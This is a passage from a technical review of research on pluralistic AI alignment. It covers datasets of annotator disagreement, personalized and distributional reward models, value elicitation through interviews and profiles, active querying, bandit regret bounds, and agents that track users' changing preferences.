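Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and got one answer of 356 words and another of 53. To resolve a disagreement like this, an assistant would have to learn how much each user likes to read. Other disagreements came from unclear tasks. For example, a user told the chatbot to pretend to be a database server, and one answer described the server while the other behaved like one. An assistant could resolve this by asking the user what she meant.

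Nobody asked the annotators for their reasons, so the causes are the researchers' interpretations. An annotator who picked the 53-word answer because the longer one contained bad advice would look like someone who likes brevity. The researchers agreed only moderately with each other about the causes. The analysis also did not compare a person's answers to the same question on two occasions, so it cannot separate persistent disagreement from temporary preferences.

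Zhang, Wang and colleagues then tested whether a reward model's scores can identify contested pairs. If they can, the gap between the two scores should be smaller for a contested pair than for an uncontested one. With Bradley-Terry models, this held for only 44% to 49% of such comparisons, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. Training on every annotator's choice instead of the majority's did not help. The distributional method of Siththaranjan and colleagues, which predicts a range of scores, did better at 55% and 57% on the two datasets, but was much worse at predicting which answer people preferred. A new version that also learned from ties and from the strength of preferences reached 62% and 58% without that loss of accuracy. The best result on either dataset was 65%, so even this method would often misidentify which pairs divide people.

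### Recording who answers and what they say they want

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records detailed information about the people giving feedback. Its 1,500 participants were English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries, and they included samples that roughly matched the British and American censuses. Participants described their values, wrote instructions for an ideal AI system, and rated how important qualities such as factual accuracy were to them.

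Most participants then held six conversations with language models: two about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant placed each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the position as a number from 1 to 100, which the participant didn't see. The PRISM dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models and 68,371 scored answers.

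Participants largely agreed that AI systems should be factual, fluent and helpful, giving these qualities average ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed about whether a system should reflect their own values, which received an average rating of 54 with a standard deviation of 26. The values people stated in the survey correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing an answer. One explanation is that when all four answers are accurate, even someone who cares most about accuracy has to choose on other grounds. This is simpler than supposing that people don't act on their stated values, though that may also be true.

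People also preferred different answers when they asked nearly identical questions. In one such case, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. Even the best-liked model in the US sample would be a participant's first choice only 45% of the time when shown with three randomly chosen others, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everyone. When the group was 100 white Americans, the average rating across the US sample tended to be higher than when it was a representative 100, but non-white participants were worse off.

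These averages assume that everyone uses the slider the same way, though two people who like an answer equally may rate it 60 and 80. Participants also chose their own topics, so a difference between two groups' ratings may come partly from what they asked. The PRISM dataset contains little evidence about the disagreement over length, because the researchers told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer so that length would not distort the ratings.

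### Giving people something to disagree about

A reader who has to choose between two short summaries cannot show that she wants a long one. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) argue that many datasets have this problem because language models write answers that express similar values.

Researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests and picked one of four answers to each. One was a language model's default answer, and the researchers had prepared the other three to represent two opposing values and a balance between them. Most of the requests concerned two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from economic and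 physical security to individual autonomy.

People's average choices spread in every direction from the balanced position. The 21 language models in the study, answering in English, were almost entirely on the secular and autonomous side. Only 41% of people had scores within the range the models covered.

Some of the spread among people may be chance. If the requests were divided evenly between the two dimensions, each person answered only about seven per dimension. If everyone picked at random among the three prepared answers, which score 0, 0.5 and 1, about a quarter of people would still average below 0.3 or above 0.7 and appear to hold distinct values. Chance is a poor explanation for the models' results, because the models all lean the same way.

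Zhang, Milli and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling as a remedy, in which including one kind of answer makes similar answers less likely to appear in the same set. They did this by asking a single model to write four answers "that represent diverse values". When models wrote the four answers independently, on average only 15% of sets included a traditional answer and 30% included one that stressed security. With the new instruction, the figures rose to 60% and 53%. Four standard training methods struggled to learn preferences for these values from the original PRISM answers, even though those answers came from 21 models. All four methods did substantially better with sets that one model had written to be diverse.

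The researchers used this approach to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from annotators in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of answers, so researchers can study disagreement about the same question. Annotators also explained 44% of their choices in writing, which gives some direct evidence about the causes of disagreement that Zhang, Wang and colleagues had to infer.

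The method still depends on what a language model treats as diverse. Even with the new instruction, four in ten sets had no traditional answer. The study could also measure variety only along dimensions the researchers had chosen in advance. If nobody thinks to include a summary that names its sources, readers who care about sources cannot show that through their choices.

### Who rates, on what scale, and how researchers combine the answers

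Once researchers have varied answers, they must decide whose ratings to use and what to do when the ratings conflict. Ali, Zhao and colleagues compared the effects of these decisions in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five chatbot answers to gender-related prompts on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings on a five-point scale. The answers came from a language model without safety filters, so many were likely to be offensive.

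Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants 44% more than white participants did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered categories, so they are not differences in average score.

People in the same group also disagreed a lot. Overall, ratings of the same answer varied in 85% of cases, but this counts even a one-point difference. If three people rated at random, their ratings would vary 96% of the time.

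Ali and colleagues then trained seven language models on different versions of the ratings. GPT-4o-mini, another language model, scored the results for toxicity and emotional awareness. The table shows how much each decision changed the scores, where 0.01 is one percentage point.

| Decision | Comparison | Quality scored | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who rates | Women or men | Toxicity | 0.035 |
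| Who rates | Liberals or conservatives | Emotional awareness | 0.049 |
| Who rates | White or Black participants | Emotional awareness | 0.046 |
| Rating scale | Five points or two | Toxicity | 0.044 |
| Disagreement | Every rating or the majority's | Toxicity | 0.084 |
| Disagreement | Every rating or unanimous ones only | Toxicity | 0.203 |
| Training method | DPO or GRPO | Toxicity | 0.139 |

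GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that scores several answers at once. The choice of rating scale mattered about as much as the choice of raters. Keeping every rating, rather than only the majority's, mattered roughly twice as much.

Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity the most, by 0.242, and concluded that disagreement contains useful information. A more cautious conclusion is that it helps to use everyone's rating, because averaging each answer's ratings reduced toxicity almost as much, by 0.229, and an average does not preserve disagreement. Requiring unanimous ratings may have worked poorly because it left too little training data. If raters disagreed in 85% of cases, only about 260 of the 1,761 answers would remain.

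The scale comparison has a different weakness. Every participant used the five-point scale, and the researchers made the shorter scales afterwards by merging categories and, for the two-point version, discarding neutral ratings. This shows what a learner loses with simplified data, but people might answer differently if they had only two options.

The study used one judge, GPT-4o-mini, to measure how much toxicity fell. A model trained on conservatives' ratings might score lower on emotional awareness because it has learned a different idea of emotional awareness from the one GPT-4o-mini applies.

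### Six kinds of feedback

People can do more than rate and compare. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared six kinds of feedback in ten control tasks, most of which involved making a simulated body move. In the summarising case, the six kinds would look like this:

| Feedback | What a reader would do |
|---|---|
| Rating | Score a summary from 1 to 10 |
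| Comparison | Pick the better of two summaries |
| Demonstration | Write a good summary herself |
| Correction | Improve the assistant's summary |
| Description | Score a feature, such as naming sources |
| Descriptive preference | Say which of two features is better |

The two descriptive kinds of feedback generally led to the best performance, though demonstrations did best in a swimming task. Adding errors to the feedback hurt ratings and comparisons more than descriptions. Combining all six kinds did not reliably help. A simple average of the six reward models matched the best single kind in one running task but did no better than a typical single kind in a walking task.

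All of this feedback was simulated by software with access to the true reward function. Its "descriptions" were numbers rather than sentences. The software sorted situations and actions into as many as 10,000 groups and reported the average reward of each, which no person could do. Every kind of feedback also came in equal amounts, although writing a summary takes far longer than picking one. The results suggest that learning from descriptions is worthwhile if people can describe what they want accurately, but they do not show that people can. They also provide no evidence about disagreement between people, because all the feedback came from one reward function.

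### Interviewing people about their values

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, used a four-step method to ask a representative sample of 500 Americans directly about their values. The study used three deliberately divisive questions that a user might ask a chatbot, including one about abortion.

1. A chatbot interviews each participant about how an AI system should respond to the question. It asks what lies behind her first answer, so that "tell her not to do it" might lead to a concern that the user should have people to lean on.
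2. The chatbot condenses the interview into a card that lists what someone with this value pays attention to when making such a choice. The participant can check whether the card describes her.
3. A language model merges cards that express the same value and writes short stories about people who move from one value to another.
4. Other participants read the stories and judge whether the person in each has become wiser.

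The results form a "moral graph". Each value is a point, and an arrow from one value to another means that participants tended to see the second as wiser in that situation. The values the arrows lead to become the AI system's target.

For summaries, one card might be about saving the reader's time and another about making sure she can defend a decision. Most readers might initially choose the first card but agree that the second is wiser for someone signing a contract. Counting initial choices would favour the first card, whereas the moral graph would favour the second for contracts and could still favour the first for news.

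In the trial, 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value was not judged the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often reached the top of the graph, although nobody had defined in advance who counted as an expert.

The method assumes that people who disagree about an answer can still agree about what would be wiser. Where they can't, the graph has no clear direction. The participants were all American and considered only three questions. The researchers also left training a model on the graph for later work, so the trial shows what people endorsed but not how a model trained on the graph would behave.

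### Writing a profile from past ratings

A second approach is to summarise a person's past ratings in words. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025), Sorensen and other colleagues have one language model read those ratings and write a short description of the values that could explain them. A second model then predicts how the person will rate a new item, given only the description and the item. For someone who rates summaries, the profile might be "wants figures and exceptions, and dislikes introductions".

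The researchers measured how much each kind of information about a person improved the predictions. Past ratings helped most, followed by the written profile and then demographic details. The profile kept more than 70% of the useful information in the ratings. For example, if the predictor gave a reader's actual choice a probability of 50% without any information about her and 71% with her past ratings, a profile that kept 70% of that gain, measured in bits, would raise the probability to about 64%.

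Grouping people with similar profiles also explained more of the variation in ratings than the most predictive demographic grouping. This is useful because Ali and colleagues found a great deal of disagreement within groups, as well as clear differences between them. For example, a profile can describe a conservative who finds an answer emotionally unaware, even though the label "conservative" alone would suggest a higher rating for emotional awareness.

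The reader can also correct a profile. If she sees "dislikes introductions" and disagrees, she can delete it, which she could not do with a list of numbers inside a reward model. But the profile is based on her ratings, so it has the same faults. If she rated in a hurry, it may list preferences that came from rushing as though they were her values.

### Inferring goals from a conversation

In a conversation, a reader can also change what she asks for. She might begin with "summarise this contract", then ask for the cancellation terms, and later say she no longer needs the section on delivery. Standard assistance games cannot represent this, because they assume one fixed reward function drawn from a known set of possibilities.

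In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) represent what a person wants as a set of goals in ordinary language that can grow, shrink and change as the person talks. They call this an open-universe assistance game. The reward is the number of current goals the assistant has satisfied.

Nobody can solve such a game exactly, since the possible goals include anything a person could say. Their approximate method, called GOOD, uses language models throughout. After each round of dialogue, it proposes several lists of goals that the person might have and removes the implausible ones. In one version, a model then compares pairs of lists and picks the more likely. Each win or loss counts for two points, and the method estimates how likely a list is as

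(points won + 1) / (points won + points lost + 2).

The assistant acts on a list if this estimate is at least 0.85 and its variance is small enough. A list with three wins and no losses qualifies, with an estimate of 0.875. With one loss, it would need eight wins.

This number is not quite a belief about the person, because all the comparisons use the same conversation. Running more of them makes the estimate look more certain, although she has said nothing new. If the model misreads her remark once, it will probably misread it the same way each time.

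Ma and colleagues tested the ranking step on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the 20 candidates were certain to include the correct answer, comparing pairs always ranked it first, while asking a model directly succeeded 56% to 63% of the time. When a model had to generate the candidates itself, comparing pairs succeeded only 33% of the time, about the same as every other method. An assistant can therefore be very good at choosing among goals and still fail because the right goal is not among the candidates.

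They also tested the full method on grocery shopping, household tasks for a simulated robot, and two kinds of programming. At least one version of GOOD matched or beat systems that only read the conversation or a summary of it, with modestly more computation. But GPT-4o-mini simulated the users, following written profiles such as a busy marketing manager with a nut allergy who wants to bake a cake. It was told not to reveal the users' preferences too quickly, but the profiles fixed those preferences in advance. Real users are often less sure what they want, which is why the method lets goals change.

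### Whose values does the interpreter supply?

Interviews, profiles and goal lists all rely on a language model to interpret a person. If a reader says "keep it short, but don't leave out anything important", the model has to decide what is important, and it may use its own standards without anyone noticing.

The models that Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested leaned towards the same values by default. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that a language model judge picked a winner in 74% of contested pairs in MultiPref, about as often as in pairs where annotators agreed. When annotators were split between an answer that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge favoured the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

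Researchers often check such judges by measuring how well they agree with people. In the study by Ali and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but models trained on different groups' ratings differed by only 3.5 to 4.9 percentage points. Random errors by the judge would mostly cancel out, but errors that leaned towards one group's idea of toxicity could create or hide a difference of that size.

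Ma and colleagues had people score a subset of their results with the same instructions as the language model judge. For the robot tasks, the scores out of 100 were:

| Method | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the whole conversation | 44 | 29 |
| GOOD, comparing pairs of goal lists | 63 | 76 |
| GOOD, asking for the likeliest list | 62 | 48 |

People and the language model judge both rated GOOD above the simpler system, which supports the main result. But people saw almost no difference between GOOD's two versions, while the language model's scores for them differed by 28 points. Ma and colleagues report a correlation of 0.85 between the two sets of scores, but with only three methods compared, this is weak evidence that the judge shares people's standards. When people and the model scored the conversations instead of the actions, their scores favored different versions of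 GOOD in both domains tested.

The interviews use a different check: participants see the result and say whether it represents them. This would catch a card that gets someone's values plainly wrong, but is less likely to catch one that expresses them more nobly than the person would have. A reader who wants short summaries because she finds reports boring might happily accept a card that says she "values clarity and focus". The stories about becoming wiser carry a similar risk, because a model biased towards one value can write a more attractive story about moving towards it.

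Predicting new ratings is a harder test, because the model cannot change what the person does next. If a value profile contained only the language model's own values, it would not help predict how readers differ. The results for value profiles are the best evidence here that an interpreter can learn something real about a person, but they don't show that its description of the person is true. "Wants figures" and "distrusts the author" could predict the same ratings from a reader, but only one would help the assistant handle a report from an author that reader trusts.

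An assistant could run a simple version of this test on its own readers. It would write a profile of each reader, use it to predict their next twenty picks, and then repeat the predictions with the profiles swapped between readers. If the swapped profiles predicted just as well, the profiles would contain nothing specific to each person. The assistant could also have two language models write profiles of the same reader and ask her about the points on which they differ, since those are where a model is most likely to have added something she never said.

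## Representing many people's values and updating on new answers

Besides writing profiles of its readers, an assistant can store what it learns about their values as numbers and update those numbers as new answers arrive. Systems that do this use estimates that can differ between people instead of a single pooled score.

### A hidden variable for each reader

In the first Bayesian example, after one reader picked the long option twice, the assistant's probability that she wanted detail rose from 0.5 to 0.88. The assistant's model specified in advance that readers wanted either detail or brevity, and how strongly. A real assistant would also have to learn from the data what kinds of reader there are.

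Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, describe each user by a hidden variable u, a list of numbers with no preset meaning. One neural network, the encoder, takes several comparisons answered by the same user and produces a probability distribution q over u. Another network takes a response y and a value of u and gives a score r(y, u). Picks follow the Bradley-Terry formula with these scores. Training adjusts both networks to maximise the average of

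log P(her pick on another pair | u) − KL(q(u | her answers), p(u)).

The first term is higher when values of u drawn from the encoder's distribution predict her pick well. The KL term penalizes distance between that distribution and a shared starting distribution p(u), so the encoder moves away from p(u) only when her answers justify it. Applying Bayes' rule exactly would mean averaging over every possible u, which takes too much computation, so the encoder learns an approximation.

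When a reader answers another question, the assistant adds the answer to the encoder's input and gets a new distribution, without retraining either network. The same process works for a new reader, starting with her first answers. The method doesn't need names or demographic details, but it does need a record of which answers came from the same person. If she gives several answers in one hurried sitting, the assistant can mistake the effects of her hurry for a lasting value, as it can with repeated questions.

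Poddar and colleagues found that scores for different values of u could have very different scales, which made it hard to train one policy for everyone. They replaced each score with the probability, given u, that the response would beat the other responses in the data. This is a Borda count for a single user. It works well when each user gets her own summaries, but a developer who averaged these probabilities across users to choose one bulletin for everyone would end up with the pooled Borda count and its faults.

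In a simulated maze where users wanted a robot to go to different places, standard reward learning averaged their goals and sent the robot to the wrong place. Poddar and colleagues' method did about as well as a system that was told each user's goal. They also trained reward models based on the language models GPT-2 and Llama 2, and report a 10 to 25% improvement over standard reward learning and distributional preference learning.

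The design of the language test explains part of this gain. The users were simulated, and one dataset had two kinds of user, one judging answers by helpfulness and the other by honesty. The researchers removed pairs of answers on which all users agreed or were undecided. If two equally common kinds of user disagree about every remaining pair, any single score predicts exactly half of their picks.

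### Positions in a shared space

Readers who disagree about which summary is best may still agree about which summaries are alike. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this agreement to reduce how much the learner has to find out about each person. One version places every response at a point in a shared space and gives each user an ideal point. The closer a response is to her ideal point, the more she likes it. If D(y) is the squared distance from response y to that point, the probability that she picks y over z increases with D(z) − D(y).

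The method also learns a few prototype points, and each user's ideal point is a weighted average of them. For example, suppose the space has one dimension, with the short summary at 0, the medium one at 1 and the long one at 2, and prototypes at 0 and 2. A user with a weight of 0.75 on the prototype at 2 has an ideal point of 1.5. The logistic formula gives a probability of 0.88 that she picks the long summary over the short one, and she is indifferent between medium and long.

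The training data are comparisons labelled with the user who made them. The developer fits the space and the prototypes to everyone's answers, and each user's weights to her own answers. When a new user arrives, the developer keeps the space and prototypes fixed and fits only her weights. Before she has answered anything, the developer can use the average of the existing users' weights as a first guess.

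The experiment in the main text used a version of OpenAI's Reddit summaries with simulated preferences, in which the majority preferred longer summaries and the minority preferred shorter ones. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted which summary a user picked. PAL received ten answers from each new user.

| Method | Users in the training data | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 58.9% | 55.4% |
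| An earlier personalised DPO | 91.0% | 55.3% |
| PAL, small version | 79.5% | 74.7% |
| PAL, large version | 92.8% | 91.6% |

The result shows that a model can place new users in groups without retraining, but the task was easy because there were only two groups and the developers gave PAL two prototypes. If users choose by length alone, one answer is enough to identify a user's group, and word counts then predict their other choices. Results were more modest for real choices between computer-generated images, where Chen and colleagues report an accuracy gain of 2.5% over the previous best method, with a much smaller model.

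Since each ideal point is an average of the prototypes, PAL cannot represent a reader who wants something more extreme than any of them. It also stores one best set of weights without recording how uncertain they are. In the one-dimensional example, if a new reader picked a long response just once, their weight on the long prototype would go to 1 unless the developer limited the adjustment. The encoder's distribution, by contrast, can stay wide after one answer, which matters when the assistant is deciding whether to ask another question.

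### Several reward functions that match the vote

A developer may not know which answers came from the same person. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses data in which several people judged each pair of responses but nobody recorded who they were. Its method learns a small set of weighted reward functions. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair, the total weight of the functions that score one response higher equals the share of people who prefer that response.

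Suppose 60% of people prefer the short summary of a report to the long one. Two reward functions match this split exactly if the one that scores the short summary higher has a weight of 0.6 and the one that scores the long summary higher has a weight of 0.4. The same functions and weights also have to match the splits on other pairs. The error is the average squared difference between the total weight of the functions that score an option higher and the share of people who prefer it.

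The developer trains one function at a time, fitting the first to the observed shares and each later one to the remaining gap, and recalculates all the weights after each addition. If the current set gives short summaries 100% of the vote but people gave them 60%, fitting pushes the next function toward scoring long ones higher. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard even for a single document, but Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of functions needed for an average squared error of ε grows only as 1/ε.

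They trained sets of up to eight functions on four datasets, including MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and Reddit summaries. Sets of two to four functions had a smaller error than any single function that always takes one side, and the gains tapered off at around six. This is a weak comparison, because a function that always takes one side cannot match a 60–40 split, while a single Bradley-Terry score can if it places the two summaries close together. The advantage of a set is that each function represents a consistent view, so the developer can train a different policy on each.

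The match is also hard to measure accurately with few votes. If 60% of people prefer the short summary and four randomly chosen people vote, the squared gap between the share of the four who prefer it and the true share averages 0.6 × 0.4 / 4, or 0.06. Even a perfectly calibrated set would show an error of this size.

A set of reward functions that matches the votes on every pair may still misrepresent people. In the earlier example, readers in two populations have different favourites, but both populations split 50–50 on every pair of summaries. Two reward functions taken from either population would therefore be perfectly calibrated for both. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairs alone cannot distinguish such populations. They aim for a set that fits the votes, and they do not claim that its members correspond to real groups.

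They also want to avoid giving weight to extreme views, and prove that a developer can remove outliers with a limited loss of calibration. The proof is of little use when people are deeply divided. It guarantees that outliers hold at most half the weight only if an outlier is defined as a function that disagrees with people more than three times as often as the best single function does. In MultiPref the average majority was 63%, so even the best function disagrees with people at least 37% of the time. An outlier would have to disagree more than 111% of the time, so no function could count as one.

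The assistant can show a new reader answers from several policies, use the policy that fits a preference she states, or choose a policy at random according to the weights. None of these methods uses her later picks to learn about her. The assistant could treat the weights as its starting belief about her and update them by Bayes' rule, but it would need to know which picks were hers.

Using complete reward functions also preserves information that separate scores for each item would lose. *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about distributional preference learning. Suppose a bulletin has room for two of three items. Items A and B are each worth 2 points to the sales staff and nothing to the researchers, and item C is the reverse. If the two groups are equally large, every item has the same distribution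 of scores, half 0 and half 2. With a complete reward function for each group, we can see that A and B together give the sales staff 4 points and the researchers none, while B and C give each group 2, which we can't see from the item distributions alone.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues find such functions without group labels by starting with many random candidates. They go through the recorded preferences in random order, keeping only the candidates that agree with each one and skipping any preference that no remaining candidate satisfies. Different orders favour different sides of a disagreement, so repeating this produces a varied set. They prove that the best policy for each group belongs in the set, but they assume that nobody makes mistakes.

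### Which questions are worth asking

Each answer takes a reader's time, so an assistant should ask only when it expects the answer to help. The value of information is the expected improvement from learning an answer before acting.

Suppose an assistant is equally unsure whether a reader wants a detailed or a brief summary. The right summary is worth 1 point to her and the wrong one −1, so writing either without asking is worth 0 on average. If the assistant first asks her to pick one, and her pick is right 73% of the time, following it earns an average of 0.73 − 0.27, or 0.46 points. The question is worth asking if the burden of answering it is less than 0.46 points to her. A more burdensome question may be worthwhile if the answer will guide many later summaries.

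A second pick of the same kind would add nothing to the value of the next summary. If it agreed with the first, the assistant would write the summary it had already planned. If it disagreed, the assistant would be back at 50–50, where either summary is worth 0. A third pick would raise the expected value to 0.64, because it could break a tie. An assistant that considered only the immediate benefit of one more question would therefore stop too early.

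Many methods avoid this by estimating how much an answer will reduce uncertainty, whether or not it changes the next action. Poddar and colleagues choose the set of comparisons whose answers they expect to reveal the most about the hidden variable, which are those on which different kinds of users disagree. Asking whether a summary should contain an invented fact would reveal almost nothing, because nearly everyone would say no. In one of their simulated tests, this method achieved the same performance with half as many questions.

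### Whom to ask

In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023), the learner chooses which teacher, or person giving feedback, should answer a randomly drawn question. All the teachers share one reward function but differ in how reliably they choose. The learner is given each teacher's reliability, β. It calculates how accurate its belief about the reward function would be, on average, after each teacher's answer, and asks the teacher whose answer would improve that accuracy most.

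They found that a less reliable teacher can be more informative. Suppose the assistant already knows that the long summary of a contract is better than the short one, but not whether the difference is 0.5 points or 3. The table shows how often three teachers would pick the long summary.

| Teacher | If the difference is 0.5 | If the difference is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never makes a mistake | 100% | 100% |
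| Fairly reliable (β = 1) | 62% | 95% |
| Nearly random (β = 0.1) | 51% | 57% |

The teacher who never makes a mistake always gives the same answer, so the assistant learns nothing about the size of the difference by asking her. If the fairly reliable teacher mistakenly picks the short summary, the assistant's belief that the difference is small rises from 0.5 to 0.89, because she is much more likely to make that mistake when the difference is small. If she picks the long one, the belief falls to 0.40. The nearly random teacher makes so many mistakes that any one of them is weak evidence about the size of the difference.

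The best teacher therefore depends on what the assistant still needs to know. If it does not know which summary is better, it should ask a teacher who never makes mistakes. When it has to weigh risks, such as whether to attempt a long summary that might contain an invented figure, it needs to know how much better one summary is than another. Barnett and colleagues prove that random questions eventually lead the learner to the true reward function, provided every teacher's reliability is positive and finite. The proof has to exclude perfect teachers because their answers never show how large a difference is.

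In practice, the learner would have to estimate each person's reliability, which it cannot distinguish from strength of preference using picks alone. Assuming that everyone shares one reward function is a larger problem for plural values. When a reader who prefers brevity picks the short summary, she is expressing what she wants, but this learner would treat her pick as a mistake that still gives some information about what everyone wants.

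### Learning while acting

An assistant usually learns while it is already serving people, so each summary it sends is also an experiment. Researchers measure the loss during this learning as regret, which is the total reward the best choices would have produced minus the total reward the learner's choices produced. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

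In *PRISM*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Yang, Chen and Sanghavi study a learner that repeatedly chooses k items from n, such as three of six candidate article summaries for a home page. The learner observes a reward for each item it shows, such as whether the reader opened it, but gets no feedback on the items it leaves out. The reward for an item can depend on the items shown with it.

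PRISM here stands for "pluralistic reward inconsistency with structural monotonicity" and is unrelated to the PRISM dataset of conversations. The condition permits contradictory feedback, including cycles in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It also covers several standard models in which each item has a fixed underlying value. It does require some regularity in how rewards change between sets. *Combinatorial Bandits without Total Order for Arms* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2021), by some of the same researchers, used a related condition, under which an item in the best set never does worse, on average, in another set than in the best one.

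In one example, a shop shows three of six suggestions to customers looking for a camera. Customers accept Nikon 35% of the time, Canon 30% and Sony 25%, whatever else the shop shows. A generic "digital camera" always brings the total for its set to 85%, so its own share depends on the other two suggestions. Beside shoes and a keyboard it gets 83%, so it looks like the best suggestion, but beside Nikon and Canon it gets only 20%. The best set is the three brands, because 90% of customers accept one of them, compared with 85% for any set that includes the generic camera.

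A simple method called upper confidence bound (UCB) can find this set. It scores each item by adding its average reward so far to an uncertainty bonus, which halves each time the item's number of showings quadruples, and then shows the k items with the highest scores. The generic camera may start with a high score, but its average falls as the shop shows it beside the brands. The condition prevents any other set from giving the brands a lower average than the best set does.

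Under the PRISM condition, UCB's regret after T rounds is at most a constant times the smaller of

k³ n log T / ε and k² √(n T log T),

where ε is the gap between the best set and the next best. Both grow more slowly than T. The researchers also prove that no method can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than n log T / ε. They call the two results nearly matching, though for sets of three they differ by a factor of 27 before counting constants.

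This learner finds one best set for everyone and does not learn who wants what. Plural values can also break the 2021 condition. Suppose 60% of readers want a short summary, 40% want a long one, and the assistant shows two summaries. The best pair has one of each, and 60% of readers choose the short one. If the assistant instead shows two nearly identical short summaries, each gets about 30%. The short summary is then chosen less often outside the best set than in it, which violates the condition. A developer would have to check that the condition holds before relying on such a guarantee.

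### When some of the loss remains

More data cannot always reduce the average loss to zero. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, consider a learner that receives picks from M sources in each of K rounds. The sources might be annotators, experts or other AI models. An ideal judge defines the right answer, but the learner never hears from that judge. Each source's probability of picking an option can differ from the ideal judge's, but that source's differences add up to at most ω over all the rounds.

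Their algorithm has regret of about √(K/M) + ω, leaving out constants and logarithms. With 10,000 rounds, 4 sources and an ω of 20, this is 50 + 20 = 70. Using 100 sources would reduce the first part to 10 but leave the second at 20, because all the sources might be biased in the same direction. They prove that no algorithm can avoid regret of the order of ω. Pooling all the picks as if they came from the ideal judge can lead to regret of up to about ω√K, or 2,000 in this example.

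Even a small lasting bias makes ω grow. If a source is wrong by one percentage point in every round, ω is 100 after 10,000 rounds and 200 after 20,000, so the average loss may not shrink.

The PRISM bound has no such permanent term because it defines success by the observed rewards. Shi and colleagues instead measure success by a judge the learner cannot see. They say they treat differences between sources as imperfections and leave it to other work to treat them as several valid objectives. If the ideal judge prefers detail and picks long summaries 73% of the time, a reader who sincerely prefers brevity and picks them 27% of the time has an ω of about 4,600 after 10,000 rounds. Whether this counts as error depends on who chose the ideal judge, and the bound takes that judge as given.

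### Values that change

So far, each reader's values have stayed the same while the assistant learned them. An assistant that assumes values stay fixed can be very slow to notice a change. In the first Bayesian example, each long pick multiplied the odds that a reader wanted detail by 2.7, and each short pick divided them by 2.7. After 20 long picks, the reader would have to make 20 short ones to bring the assistant back to 50–50.

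The assistant could instead assume a 5% chance that her preference changes between one pick and the next. Its belief that she wants detail would then never rise above about 0.97, however many long picks she made, and three short picks would lower it to 0.32. But three short picks would lower it just as much if she was only busy that week.

An assistant that can talk to its users can ask them questions, and they can correct it. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) built an agent that keeps short written notes on each user. Before acting on an unclear request, it looks for a relevant note and asks a question if it finds none. If the user corrects it afterwards, it adds a note or rewrites an old one.

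The researchers tested the agent with 40 users making household requests to a simulated robot and 20 users shopping online. Language models played the users, but a fixed set of rules judged the purchases. The agent first learned each user's preferences, then faced new requests without feedback. The researchers then changed the preferences, let the agent learn again, and retested it. The table shows how often the agent succeeded.

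| Agent | Household, before | Household, after | Shopping, before | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps no notes | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Only asks beforehand | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Only accepts corrections | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Does both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the household tasks, the agent that could only ask questions did worse after preferences changed than the agent with no notes. Once it had written down that someone's favourite drink was Coke, the request seemed clear, so it stopped asking and kept bringing Coke. In shopping it improved after the change, so outdated notes are not always this harmful. Corrections mattered most in both domains. Adding questions gained only half a point in the second household test, which is within the margin of error, but it prevented many early mistakes.

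Liang and colleagues also show that if a user's preferences change C times over T requests, a share γ of the requests is ambiguous, and the agent can ask q questions with m options each, the expected number of mistakes is at most on the order of C + γT/mᑫ. With three changes, 1,000 requests of which a tenth are ambiguous, and two questions with four options each, this gives 3 + 100/16, or about 9. The formula assumes that each answer splits the remaining possibilities evenly, that the user corrects the first mistake after each change, and that this correction tells the agent everything it needs. Real readers often don't correct a bad summary. Their preferences also change gradually, whereas those of the simulated users changed all at once.

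A correction can also have more than one meaning. In one example, the agent brings Kate a Coke and she says she prefers tea when she is sleepy. Her general preference has not changed, so the agent should add a condition to its note. When she later wants coffee instead of tea, the agent should replace part of the note. If she had picked a drink without saying anything, the agent could not have told these cases apart.

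### When the system helps to form the values

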